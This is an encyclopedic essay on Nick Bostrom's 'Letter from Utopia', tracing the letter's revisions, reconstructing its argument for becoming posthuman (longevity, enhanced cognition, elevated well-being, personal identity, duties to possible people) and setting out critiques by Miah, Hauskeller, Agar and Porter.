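# Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia": its argument, its critics and its use in debates about the future of AI

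## What the letter says and how it changed between versions

Nick Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a short piece of fiction written as a letter from the future. The sender, who does not yet exist, greets the reader as "Dear Human", describes a life far better than any human life so far, and asks the reader to help bring it about. The sender signs as "Your Possible Future Self" but writes on behalf of a whole population, who call their lives "Utopia". Some of them are what living people could become, some are what children not yet born could become, and some are "artificial persons" whom humans might one day make. All of them are possible persons, who will exist only if others make certain choices.

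Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and he founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in 1997. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic biological limits such as ageing, limited intelligence and suffering. His paper "Transhumanist Values" lists the improvements transhumanists discuss: a much longer healthy life, an end to disease and unnecessary suffering, and greater intellectual, physical and emotional capacities. Radical enhancement means raising such capacities far beyond the present human range, rather than curing an illness or making a small improvement. A posthuman has at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology,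 and the letter's sender has several. It is less clear how committed Bostrom himself is to transhumanism. On his website he calls it a misconception that he is a "gung-ho transhumanist", and explains that many of his papers only trace out what follows from particular assumptions.

Bostrom had already used a story to make an argument in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). In the fable, a dragon eats thousands of people every day while a king, his people and an assembly of "Dragonologists" work out how to respond. The dragon stands for ageing, which the title of the Spanish translation calls a tyrannical dragon that people can bring down. Unlike the fable, which is about getting rid of something terrible, the letter is mostly about what might come afterwards.

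### From the remembered moment to the plea

This summary follows the current text, version 3.3 of 2020. The sender begins by asking whether the reader has ever known a moment of bliss, perhaps in inspired work, in love, in a triumph with friends, in hearing a melody, or in a prayer that seemed heard. The best of these moments make people wonder why life can't always be like this. But within an hour the "ever-falling soot of ordinary life" has covered everything. The commuter trains run again, and people are even a little relieved, because "we are not built for lasting bliss". After a while they stop believing that the higher state is possible, and then they can no longer conceive of it. The sender wants to prevent this last step. Such peak experiences are evidence of how good life can be, and people discard that evidence because they cannot keep the feeling.

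The reader's best moment only points towards the sender's life, and is no closer to it than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. The sender has read every human library in an instant and has experienced human life in jungle, slum, palace, sweatshop and farm. The relations among these particulars matter more than their quantity, because some ideas can form only on a base of experience that wide, and some depths open only to a mind that has those ideas. The sender is therefore more than a human with a better memory, and feels more than the word "happy" can convey. The reader does not have to understand this, only to keep the best of human life in view and move towards it one step at a time. The change, however deep, can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. It requires a changed "physical situation through technology", and meditation, wishful thinking or an act of parliament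 will not bring it about.

The sender then names three transformations that humans must learn to carry out. The first is to secure life. The sender calls the body "a deathtrap" that lasts seven decades with luck, which is less time than a tree gets and too little for a soul to mature. Humans should fight infection, violence, malnutrition, heart failure and cancer, but turn their "biggest gun" on ageing. They must first learn to control the body's biochemistry, and later they will find ways to move their minds to "more durable media". Until then they should keep liquid nitrogen as a backup, an allusion to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. The sender adds that if a life is good, any death is premature before the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains.

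The second transformation is to expand cognition, and the sender supports it with something close to an argument. Human brains have special faculties for music, humour, mathematics, eroticism and gossip, among others. The world would be much poorer without music, yet people owe music to the ear, not the lyre. The sender asks what else might be "in the air" that no human has the faculty to perceive. The analogy cannot show that such goods exist, but it does show why their absence from human experience would be poor evidence against them, since a species without hearing would not miss music. General intelligence also has to grow, both as a means, because the journey will fail without insight, and as an end, because Utopia will exist in awareness.

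The third is to elevate well-being. The sender's people have so much pleasure that they "sprinkle it in our tea". The sender does not dwell on the worst suffering, since readers already know how urgent its relief is, but adds that there is "also an upside imperative", a much less familiar duty to make possible enjoyments that no human being has yet had. The sender also cautions that all emotions have a function, that careless weeding could leave the soil less fertile, and that "fools will build fools' paradises". The passage therefore ends with a call for patience, while the matching refrains on life and cognition call for redoubled effort.

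The sender has "no blueprint for Utopia, no timetable or roadmap" and can give only an assurance that a much better life is possible. An imagined reader objects that the quest for utopia has historically been a dangerous folly. The sender half agrees. Utopia in the letter is the hope that the scattered good moments of human lives might one day fit together into a new kind of life, not a place or "a form of social organization". Still, the sender concedes that pursuing it may well bring out the worst in people. The letter compares those who seek a brighter future to moths, many of which have burned on the way, and warns the reader to "swerve if you smell your wingtips singeing". Even so, the sender insists that every problem has a solution and that "My existence breaks no law of nature." This is limited reassurance, because something can be physically possible and yet humans may never reach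 it, or may reach it only through terrible harm.

Seven short questions and answers follow. The sender says that suffering in Utopia is a trace of salt on the cheeks of those who were around before, and that a melting snowman is tragedy enough. Bodies are made of flesh, "Or not, as the case may be." Death still surrounds all life in the end, so Bostrom is not promising immortality. Guilt is the knowledge that "we could have created Utopia sooner", which is in some tension with the earlier advice to go easy on "paradise-engineering". A reader who feels that guilt has a reason to hurry, but the sender never says how much risk hurrying is worth. The sender then pleads, "Please, help us come into existence!", and finally asks for something greater than human life at its best, a life "that is truly humane".

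No superintelligent AI appears in the letter. It mentions artificial persons in one sentence, as people who might come to live in Utopia rather than as its builders, and the sender's own vast mind is something a human reader could grow into. Bostrom had certainly thought of superintelligent machines, since "Transhumanist Values" includes them among the themes of transhumanism. He still left them out of the 2020 version, six years after publishing *Superintelligence*, a book about them.

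### Fifteen years of revision

The earliest text, Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2005), is dated 31 December 2005 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he co-founded. A Spanish translation came out within a month. By November 2007 the letter had reached version 1.4, which Andy Miah, a scholar of science communication, cited when he announced his reply, *Letter to Utopia* (2007). Bostrom published the letter in the journal *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology* on 9 April 2008, in the same issue as Miah's reply, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* reprinted it that year. Version 1.9 dates from 2010. Jill Drouillard translated it into French as *Lettre d'Utopie* (Bostrom, 2010), and there is also an Italian translation. The blog Qualia Computing has the full 2010 English text under the title *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist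 Media* (Bostrom, 2010).

The outline hardly changed in all this time. The wording changed a great deal.

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transformation | "Extend your healthy lifespan" | "Secure life!" | "Secure life" |
| Second transformation | "Boost your cognitive capacities" | "Upgrade cognition!" | "Expand cognition" |
| Image for the ageing body | a cage | a burning paper hut | a burning paper hut |
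| Invitation to a ball | yes | yes | no |
| Distance to Utopia | "another million light years" | "a million light-year ascent" | the word "sun" and the sun |
| On religion | "This is not a religious vision" | no advice on "matters theological" | no advice on "matters theological or political" |
| Freed beast | yes | no | no |
| Questions and answers | no | yes | yes |
| Whether Utopia comes about | "depends on your actions" | "depends on your actions" | "is something you can influence" |

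Two of the images that Bostrom cut from the 2020 text had helped convey the letter's ideas. In the 2005 and 2010 versions, the sender compares the letter to an invitation to a ball that will take place only if the guests turn up, which clearly illustrates how possible people depend on the living. The sender also says that if eight kilometres separate the reader's ordinary level from the highest peak the reader knows, Utopia lies a million light years further up. Some admirers of the letter have not welcomed the cuts.

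The passage about the beast was cut earlier, by 2010. Near the end of the 2005 text, the sender tells readers not to accept sickness, stupidity and a narrow range of experience as their natural confinement. The sender says the bars will break one day, and asks what could be sadder then than a freed animal that keeps pacing "the confines of its former cage". The passage echoes a line from the first transformation, "aging is a cruel cage". That line was still there in May 2007, when a medievalists' blog posted a long excerpt under the title *Letter from Utopia* (2007), but it was gone from the 2008 reprint in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. *Life is the Road to Utopia, If You Can Stay On It*, on the longevity site Fight Aging!, quotes the 2008 text, in which the first transformation ends with the hope of "a secure home". The beast passage may have been cut because the cage line it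 echoed was gone, although the image of a fence around human stupidity survives in every version.

Bostrom's treatment of religion softened between versions. The 2005 text has the flat denial shown in the table, and its list of blissful moments contains nothing religious. By 2010 he had replaced the denial with a refusal to give theological advice and added "during worship" to the list. In 2020 he changed that phrase to "when you prayed, and felt heard". The means the letter proposes are still material, but a believer can now recognise her own best moment among the examples.

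Bostrom also made the sender less certain. In 2005 the sender writes "If all goes well, you will one day become me." By late 2007 this had become "I hope you will become me", as quoted in Miah's *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (2007). The last row of the table shows a similar change, and the closing lines of the 2020 version add "I believe" to the promise that human ingenuity will find a way. Some of the technical language also disappeared. The first version uses the phrase "migrating into computers" and sets the goal of "Asymptotically zero involuntary mortality over cosmological timescales", so parts of it read like a position paper in the first person. Later versions keep the goal but express it in terms of guns, huts and flames.

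### Why a letter

The letter is a parable in the sense that it is an invented situation meant to move readers to a decision. It has almost no plot. A stranger whose existence depends on the reader asks for help, and the lesson lies in how the reader responds.

The letter form lets Bostrom describe posthuman life through a fictional sender who has lived it. Nobody has lived such a life, so an essayist can only conjecture about it and has to keep saying so. The sender reports from experience ("My contemporaries and I bear witness") and, having also experienced human life in many forms, can compare the two. The sender keeps admitting that language is not up to the task, and likens the pen to a weapon against a charging war elephant. In an essay, repeated admissions like these would suggest that the writer had nothing definite in mind, but they are what one would expect from someone who has supposedly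 been there.

But the letter's sender is fictional. Bostrom has no more access to Utopia than his readers do, so the sender's assurance is no evidence that such a life is possible or would be good. The sender could have written only if the plea had already succeeded. The only real evidence in the letter is any memory the reader has of an hour far better than the rest, which is perhaps why Bostrom starts there. Concluding from that hour that a posthuman life would be worth wanting requires premises that the sender never has to state.

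## The argument for becoming posthuman

Bostrom wrote the letter while he was working out the same ideas in academic papers. The closest to it is Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), which he presented in draft at an Oxford seminar on 30 January 2006. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2005) covers some of the same ground more briefly. Read alongside these papers, the letter comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

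1. Lives far better than any human life so far are possible. (Both papers argue for this, the 2008 paper at more length.)
2. Such a life would be good for us, by values that are in some sense already ours. (*Transhumanist Values* defends this with a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis.)
3. A human who became posthuman in the right way would still be the same person. (The 2008 paper defends this by comparing the change to growing up.)
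4. The people who would live such lives depend on us, and this gives us a reason to act. (Neither paper argues for this at length, though *Transhumanist Values* touches on it.)

Conclusion: we should work to secure life, expand cognition and elevate well-being.

The conclusion is stronger than anything in the 2008 paper, where Bostrom argues only that becoming posthuman *could* be very good for most people. He sets aside objections that it is impossible, that it would require too much sacrifice or risk, and that it would be bad for society. A reader could therefore accept all four premises and still reject the call to "redouble your effort", because the sacrifice or risk might be too great.

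### Better lives than any so far

The letter's three transformations match the three "general central capacities" by which the 2008 paper defines a posthuman.

| Transformation in the letter | Capacity in the 2008 paper | Bostrom's main evidence that more would be good |
|---|---|---|
| Secure life | Healthspan: staying fully healthy, active and productive | Most old people want to go on living |
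| Expand cognition | Cognition: memory, reasoning and attention, plus special faculties such as music and humour | Gifted people want to become more gifted |
| Elevate well-being | Emotion: enjoying life and responding to it with fitting feelings | People already work hard to improve their feelings and character |

The evidence is best for healthspan. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, although 64% of the same people said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. He concludes that people's stated wishes about long life are unreliable and that old people are better judges. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that another year is usually worth having at 90, but much weaker evidence about another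 year at 900, because nobody has lived that long.

For cognition, Bostrom relies on anecdote and personal observation, and he admits in a footnote that talented people may have become talented because they already cared more. He is most guarded about emotion, where he takes no position on whether posthuman levels of pleasure are possible, although the letter's sender claims to have silos of pleasure.

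The letter's evidence for better lives begins with the reader's own best moment. Such a moment shows that a human brain can produce states far better than its usual ones, but not that still better states are possible. A life with many more such moments would be better, unless their quality depends on their rarity, which it might. Bostrom concedes that humans as now built may be unable to sustain such states without something like mania, though he suggests that other minds could steer by gradients of pleasure in the way humans steer by pleasure and pain.

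The comparison with music is meant to fill this gap by giving a real case of a good that exists only for creatures with the right faculty. Humour and mathematics are arguably further cases. If several faculties have each made a new kind of good possible, we can reasonably guess that others would too. But new faculties also make new kinds of suffering possible, as when out-of-tune playing bothers a listener with perfect pitch.

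Bostrom's more general argument is based on how many possible lives remain unexplored. He calls the set of lives open to someone with human capacities S<sub>H</sub> and the set open to someone with posthuman capacities S<sub>P</sub>, and he thinks S<sub>P</sub> is enormously larger. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. Even before anyone explored this land, the tribe could reasonably expect to find something valuable there.

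If S<sub>P</sub> contains all of S<sub>H</sub>, then the best posthuman life must be at least as good as the best human one. This leaves open how much better that life would be and how likely anyone is to reach it. Bostrom accepts that the larger set also contains worse lives. And S<sub>P</sub> may not contain all of S<sub>H</sub>, because some goods may depend on human limits. Courage in the face of certain death may be one. Bostrom replies to a similar objection that a posthuman could still be vulnerable, dependent and limited. So it is quite plausible that some posthuman lives would be better than any human life, but this claim covers only the best cases, not typical ones.

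### Would it be good for us?

The sender of the *Letter from Utopia* predicts that a human who visited "for but a day" would call Utopia home from then on. The epigraph to Bostrom's 2008 paper is a similar thought from the philosopher George Berkeley, that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would return to earth, even to its brightest throne, with more loathing than we would feel on entering a dungeon.

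This kind of test rests on Lewis's theory that something is a value for a person if and only if the person would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking about it. A thing can therefore be a value for someone who doesn't want it yet. Bostrom uses romantic love as a comparison. Young children can't see why adults make such a fuss about it, yet on Lewis's theory love may already be a value for them, because of what they would want if they knew it fully. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that parts of posthuman life may be values for us now in the same way. If so, pursuing them would not mean giving up human values for alien ones.

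The word "may" matters because Lewis's theory allows for values we can't yet appreciate, but we can't use it to identify them. Bostrom's conclusion in that paper is suitably modest. He holds that the core transhumanist value is the *opportunity to explore* posthuman life, which doesn't guarantee that we would want to remain posthuman.

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) doubts that we have even this much reason, because unknowns cannot serve as reasons. He can sensibly agree to go kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because he believes it is safe and will be fun, and he likes the idea of flying. He can give no such reasons for wanting a life "beyond words and imagination". His objection seems right about the sender's life but wrong about the early stages of enhancement, which we can want for ordinary reasons such as better health or a better memory.

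Another problem is that the visit might change the visitor. The sender says that every second in Utopia would blow the reader's mind "had its amperage not first been increased". A visitor would therefore need an improved mind to take the place in, and the improvement may alter the standards by which the visitor judges Utopia. An addictive drug could also make most people want to stay. Lewis's phrase "want to want" partly addresses this problem, since an addict can crave a drug and wish not to, but it does not help if the visit changes those higher wishes as well.

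The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not learn any other way and changes the standards by which they judge it. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) applies her idea to radical enhancement. He thinks we can choose only by our present values, but that these already include some openness to change. Children usually want to grow up, even if they sense that adults care about different things. But nobody has observed a posthuman in the way that children can observe adults or medical students can observe doctors. Blackford therefore compares radical enhancement to an open-ended and risky adventure, and recommends moderate enhancements first, with pauses to take stock. This is close to the sender's own advice to go "one step at a time". It is a better test than the visit because the person judging each step is still much like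 the person who took it.

A day visitor also gives nothing up, because home and family are still there in the evening. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar is mainly concerned with what a permanent resident would lose. Agar opposes radical enhancement, and summarises some of the book's main arguments in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010). He holds that what one species rightly values may have no value for another. Blackford reports that Agar grants that people want longer lives and sharper minds, but worries that in gaining these they would lose other things they value, such as their attachments to the people and causes they now love. *Book review* (Bronstein, 2010) takes Agar's major objection to be that we have no evidence that posthumans would share our values, relationships or culture. Bronstein agrees, and points out that few humans much enjoy the pastimes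 of chimpanzees.

Bostrom's best answer predates the book. It appears in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (Hughes and Bostrom 2007), in which each author replies to an earlier essay by Agar. Bostrom concedes that a thing isn't good for humans just because some posthuman would value it. But he argues that human values, looked at carefully, already include some that only posthuman capacities could fully satisfy. His example is eliminating horrible diseases, a goal Agar accepts. Anyone who wants never to get cancer, at any age, already wants something posthuman. If all lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years.

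This argument works well for health, but a person who wants to avoid cancer need not want to read every library in an instant. Showing that enhancement would serve one value also does not show that the others would survive it. Bostrom's concession is awkward for the letter too, because its sender is a posthuman vouching for posthuman life.

The 2008 paper does more to answer Agar's worry. Bostrom imagines someone celebrating a 170th birthday who has invented new art forms and speaks a language that grew out of English, but who still listens to music and helps people in trouble. He adds that a listener who has learnt to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs. Such a person seems to have kept most of what Agar wants to protect. The letter's sender is a harder case, describing human culture as a coral reef built up "by the efforts of homunculi" and human life stories as "biography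 fishes". The sender seems fond of us in the way that someone looking into an aquarium is fond of the fish, and it is hard to be sure that a being who sees us this way still values what we value.

### Would it still be you?

A life can be good without being good for you to turn into. In the 2008 paper, Joe Bloggs recognises that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It doesn't follow that Bloggs should want to become Haydn, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality on the way, and there might be no Bloggs left to benefit. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman is different because a person could keep all of these. The case is strongest, he says, if:

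- the changes add to old capacities without sacrificing any;
- they happen gradually;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- the person can still use the old capacities from time to time;
- old memories and many basic desires remain;
- many old relationships remain;
- the whole change fits the story the person tells about their own life.

He does not insist on every condition, since nobody does so for migration or religious conversion.

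Bostrom's main argument compares becoming posthuman to growing up. The comparison was in the letter from early on. In the excerpt that the medievalists' blog posted as *Letter from Utopia*, the sender describes the challenge to humans as "To grow up." In the 2008 paper, Bostrom turns the comparison into a dilemma. On a generous account of identity, a baby and the adult it becomes are the same person, so a human who becomes posthuman through changes no more profound also remains the same person. On a strict account, becoming posthuman may end the original person, but so does growing up, and nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

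The comparison fails in at least one way. No adult chose to grow up, and a baby has no marriage, projects or settled view of what matters, all of which an adult could lose by becoming posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change might be bad for a version of Mr Bloggs who is devoted to his wife, whose central wish is that he stay human. But he treats this man as a special case, since most commitments could survive the change. Perhaps they could, but someone whose mind has far outgrown her friends' might keep every promise to them and still lose the friendships.

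Bostrom also says that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would regard a failure to do so as a misfortune. No doubt we would, but presumably because we would be judging by what was normal for our species, just as an inability to fly is a misfortune for a bird but not for a human.

A separate worry is that gradual change could leave the first and last years of a life with almost no ties between them, even if memory and intention closely tie each year to the next. The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued on these grounds that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because the person at the end would no longer be the person at the start. Bostrom replies that people can have projects lasting centuries, that enhancement could improve memory, and that Glannon's reasoning would make it undesirable for a small child to grow up. He also considers a prisoner whose pardon turns one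 remaining day of life into forty years, 14,610 times as long. The prisoner may be stunned, but doesn't cease to exist. These replies deal with length fairly well but are less convincing about what would fill the time. If a reader became the sender, the memory of the reader's whole life would survive as one story among a vast number, and it is unclear whether that is enough to make them the same person.

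Bostrom offers a fallback in *Transhumanist Values*, where he says that identity isn't everything and that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves lived on and flourished. That is a coherent thing to want, but it changes the letter's appeal, since the reader's sacrifices would then be for someone else.

### People who do not exist yet

The senders all say they need the reader's help, but they need it for different reasons. Helping one's own future self is ordinary prudence, since the reader already exists and stands to gain. Children who will be born whatever the reader does need help only to live well. But the artificial persons, and anyone else who would otherwise never live, need help to exist at all, so they mean "Please, help us come into existence!" literally.

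Many people think that nobody can have a claim to be brought into existence. If the reader throws the letter away and the future people it describes never exist, there is nobody who has been wronged or disappointed. Philosophers call a view *person-affecting* if it bases our duties on the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. On such a view, the plea for existence is moving but gives no reason to act.

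The reply is that good lives are worth adding because they make the world better, even if nobody would miss them. Defenders of this view often point out that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, even though refusing to do so leaves no child better off. If the badness of a possible life counts against creating it, it is odd for the goodness of one to count for nothing. Opponents can answer that the miserable child would exist and have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never born would not exist to have one. The letter doesn't settle this dispute. It makes refusing to create possible people feel like abandoning them, but it does so by giving them a voice that Bostrom invented.

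*Transhumanist Values* makes a weaker claim. If there will be future people anyway, Bostrom says, we may prefer them to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile. This compares two populations and does not require us to add anyone. He also limits what the interests of possible people can justify. Suppose someone could painlessly kill all six billion living humans and replace them with six billion very similar ones. Bostrom says we ought to resist this strongly, because "Human beings are not disposable." By the same reasoning, posthumans should not simply replace the people alive today.

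### Speed and care

The letter's sender feels guilty for not creating Utopia sooner, but also advises going easy on paradise-engineering. *Transhumanist Values* contains the same tension. In it, Bostrom notes that 150,000 people die every day without any chance of becoming posthuman, and concludes that, other things being equal, we should move as quickly as possible. But he also calls global security the project's most fundamental and "nonnegotiable" requirement.

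Bostrom had already explained in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) why security should come first. He estimates there that every second of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even if all of them would be biological. For a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, that loss is a strong reason to hurry, but reducing the risk of never colonising the supercluster matters more because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years is only 1% of a billion years, so it would be worth accepting to cut that risk by one percentage point. The disasters to avoid are *existential risks*, which would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. On this view, the sender's guilt makes sense only for delays that did not improve safety.

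The answer is different for a person-affecting utilitarian, who cares only about people who already exist. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom says that such a person must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he quantifies this trade-off for AI far more capable than humans. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and success would raise this to 1,400. If launching such an AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching now gives more expected years of life than never launching whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If waiting can make the launch safer, the best choice in his model is often to delay, though usually by less than ten years. Bostrom deliberately leaves out the interests of possible future people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*,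 reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

So the letter's senders want different things. A reader who hopes to become one of them needs Utopia to arrive within a human lifetime, and has some reason to accept risks to get it. People who might come into existence at any time in the next billion years would lose very little from a delay but everything from a catastrophe. The sender writes on behalf of both groups but signs as "Your Possible Future Self", a member of the group that needs Utopia soon.

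## What the letter's critics object to

### An answer in kind

Miah answered with a letter of his own, which opens "Dear Posthumanity" and ends "Your Previous Self". It is friendly and often funny, but he doesn't quite trust the sender of the original. He asks who nominated this one posthuman to write for everybody, and whether the sender is a leader or the whole population wrote the letter together, like a wiki. Miah says he can't speak for everyone on his own side, such as people who are suffering or those in countries where a monotonous commute would be something to work towards. This last remark is apt, since commuter trains are Bostrom's main example of how dreary ordinary life is.

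Bostrom could answer that a single posthuman would be enough to illustrate how good a life might be. But the sender also asks readers to create a whole population, and in any large population somebody is probably unhappy. In the 2020 text's only line about society, the sender compares it to a tapestry with "its weavers equal to its threads", but doesn't explain what happens to people who want to leave.

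Miah is also wary of anyone who claims to be a higher kind of being. He reminds the sender that racial science has not completely disappeared, and insists that enhancement gives nobody greater entitlements than he has. In the letter's defence, the sender claims no entitlements and only asks for help. Transhumanists also deny that moral status depends on species. But *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) quotes a transhumanist FAQ according to which posthumans could have "at least the same level of moral status" as present humans. The words "at least" allow posthumans a higher status, which is the ranking Miah fears.

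Miah finds the sender out of touch for opening with the wish that the letter may find the reader at peace and in prosperity. Prosperity is very unevenly distributed, he says, and he is not sure that he is at peace himself, since his government is at war while he listens to classical music on the radio. This is a little unfair, since the line is only a greeting and the sender lists violence and malnutrition among the killers to fight, as the 2007 text also did. Miah also asks how Utopia got its own peace, and whether that took great conflicts or the suppression of certain ideas and ways of life. The letter doesn't say. Bostrom could fairly reply that nobody can write the history of something that hasn't happened, but a reader deciding whether to help would still want to know who is likely to bear the burden of creating Utopia and who would get there first.

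Miah's best objection is about love. He can't separate the bliss he and his partner have shared from the hardship they have endured. He doesn't think hardship is good in general. Raising a child is hard, and so is a lifetime of kidney stones, but we would be right to seek only the first. Most of his own hardships have been more like raising a child, and he would like to keep them.

Bostrom can accept much of this. The first transformation would deal with the kidney stones, and the sender warns against weeding out the wrong things by reminding the reader that all emotions have a function. A defender could add that difficulty is different from suffering. Parents may value the effort of raising a child, but few would insist on the exhaustion if they could have everything else without it. This defence works less well for Miah's own example, because the couple's love presumably grew stronger from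 getting through something that might have gone badly. The first posthumans in the letter's Utopia would still remember their hardships and could keep whatever these had added to their marriages and friendships, but their children would have no such hardships to remember.

Miah also asks how anyone could know that they had "the wisdom to do it right", which the sender says humans need before they go far with paradise-engineering. He thinks that people have often moved faster than the world was ready for without very bad results, and that strict precaution might keep humans from ever reaching Utopia. The letter contains two partial answers to his question. The sender urges redoubled effort on cognition but patience on well-being, which suggests that people should become cleverer before they redesign their feelings. The sender also compares humans to a moth that should swerve when it smells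 its wingtips singeing, which suggests that early damage can serve as a warning. But people would still have to judge whether they were wise enough to redesign their own intelligence, and they could learn from early damage only if they survived it.

In a postscript, Miah reports that a second letter has arrived, apparently from the sender's successors. According to this letter, everything has gone wrong, and humans should ignore any "Letter from Utopia" because its senders are trying to mislead them.

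The joke shows how little evidence an invented witness provides. We normally believe a witness because she would have told a different story if events had gone differently. Bostrom's sender would not have, and neither would Miah's successors, so neither the sender's praise nor the successors' warning is evidence about Utopia. If both letters were real, we would have some reason to trust the second more. The first sender needs us to believe the letter in order to exist, which is a strong motive to exaggerate, and the successors know what happened next.

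### The land of plenty

Miah entertains the idea that the sender might be real, while Michael Hauskeller, in *Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012), is more interested in where such visions come from. Cockaigne was an imaginary medieval land where food and drink fell from the sky, nobody became ill or died, and people slept with whomever they liked without shame. Hauskeller regards transhumanism as the same kind of wish-fulfilment and uses the letter as one of his examples. Great understanding plays only a small part in the ancient myths, so for that wish he turns to the alchemists, who hoped that the philosopher's stone would bring wisdom and immortality as well as gold. They believed that metals naturally strive to become gold and that the alchemist only helps them along.

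Hauskeller sees the same belief in Bostrom's comparison of becoming posthuman to growing up, and objects that the comparison makes the posthuman future seem inevitable. The letter has similar passages that he doesn't mention. The sender will follow the reader "like the flower that follows the seed", and Utopia has been the direction of humanity's "unknown aspiration" since the first stone tool. But the charge of inevitability doesn't fit the letter, since most seeds never become flowers and the sender begs for help because Utopia may never come about. The letter does suggest that humans are *meant* to become posthuman, though, and gives no reason to think so.

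The origin of an idea can't make it false, so the age of the wish doesn't discredit it. Bostrom readily admits that the wish is old, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) opens with the claim that the desire for new capacities is as ancient as our species. Old wishes also sometimes come true. Miah mentions Icarus to show that people could imagine flying long before they could do it, and the myth would have been a poor argument against aeroplanes. Hauskeller himself grants that utopian dreams have stimulated social and scientific progress, and that the alchemists made discoveries that helped chemistry and medicine.

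It can, however, affect how far we should trust our own reactions. If stories of endless youth and pleasure have always thrilled people, whether or not there was any prospect of either, then a reader's excitement at the letter is very weak evidence about the future. This matters more for the letter, whose sender openly hopes to kindle a desire in the reader, than for Bostrom's papers, whose arguments don't depend on anyone being excited.

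Hauskeller also thinks that accounts of posthuman life only look like descriptions. He draws on the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that some speech acts aim to change the world to match their content. An order, for example, succeeds if people do what it says, whereas a weather report succeeds if it matches the weather. Hauskeller says that transhumanist utopias combine an order to support radical enhancement with a promise of unimaginable pleasures as the reward. Some transhumanists add that we have a moral duty to help, which would make refusing a crime as well as a mistake. The letter's "upside imperative" fits this pattern well.

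But the letter is openly a plea, and Hauskeller's point has more force against writing presented as a neutral forecast. If the letter does contain a promise, it is an odd one. We can usually complain to whoever made a promise that fails, but if this one fails, its sender will never have existed.

Hauskeller also complains that imagining a bright future makes the present look dull. Bostrom's 2008 paper imagines music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak", and Hauskeller thinks the comparison already makes us value Mozart a little less. In his view, human life comes to seem deficient because transhumanists paint the alternative in such bright colours, not because it is obviously deficient to begin with. They often darken the human side too, as Bostrom does with the slime pouring from the dragon's jaws in his fable. The letter does both, describing silos of pleasure in Utopia and sleepwalkers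 on commuter trains.

In the letter's favour, the sender begins with the best hours of human life and ends by calling human life at its best "wonderful". Comparisons can also correct our judgement. Surgery without anaesthetic looks much worse to us than it did to people who had no alternative, and we are right. So the comparison with Utopia is unfair to present life only if Utopia would not be as good as the sender says.

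Hauskeller's most serious charge is that the imagery hides how little we know. He argues that radical changes to human nature are dangerous, that nobody knows whether they would work as hoped, and that glorious descriptions make the risks seem acceptable. One of his examples is Nicholas Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), which dismissed the precautionary principle on the grounds that the possible benefits were comparable to the almost infinite harms imagined by opponents of enhancement. By 2010, as Hauskeller notes, Agar had changed his mind and embraced the principle. Agar was right to drop the argument, because a huge possible benefit doesn't cancel a huge possible harm unless we also know something about how likely each is.

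Hauskeller quotes the million-light-year ascent and the pleasure in the tea, but not the advice to wait for wisdom, although Miah's reply shows that this advice was in the letter by 2007. With that advice, the moths and the fools' paradises, the 2020 text contains a lot of warning for a short letter, and it would be unfair to say that Bostrom hides the dangers of the journey. But all these warnings are about getting to Utopia. The sender never doubts that it will be good to be there, and a delighted resident could hardly do so. Hauskeller is right about this, and Bostrom is less careful here than in his 2008 paper.

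### Can posthumans have it all?

Porter asks whether the life the sender describes is coherent. He suspects that "posthuman" may just be a name for a fantasy of "having it all", and quotes the letter's answer about tragedy, which in the 2010 version reads "There is tragedy in Snowman's melting. Mass murders are not required." By 2020 Bostrom had cut the mention of mass murders. Porter thinks most of us would call a melting snowman trivial, and some might accuse Bostrom of trivialising tragedy.

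One of Porter's arguments comes from Susan Levin, who wrote about transhumanists and ancient philosophy in the same journal issue. For Plato and Aristotle, ideals were guides that humans could approach but never reach. To aspire to something we have to recognise that we lack it, so a life that lacked nothing might leave no room for aspiration. Levin adds that transhumanists also rely on such contrasts. They describe posthumans as better, stronger and smarter than humans, and even in the letter's Utopia something has to count as a tragedy.

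The snowman can also be read as Bostrom's answer that some contrast has to remain, but perhaps a small one is enough. Two good things can contrast if one is better than the other. A music lover can tell a great performance from a good one without sitting through a terrible one. The letter also describes a life that still has something to aspire to, since the sender calls society in Utopia "never-finished".

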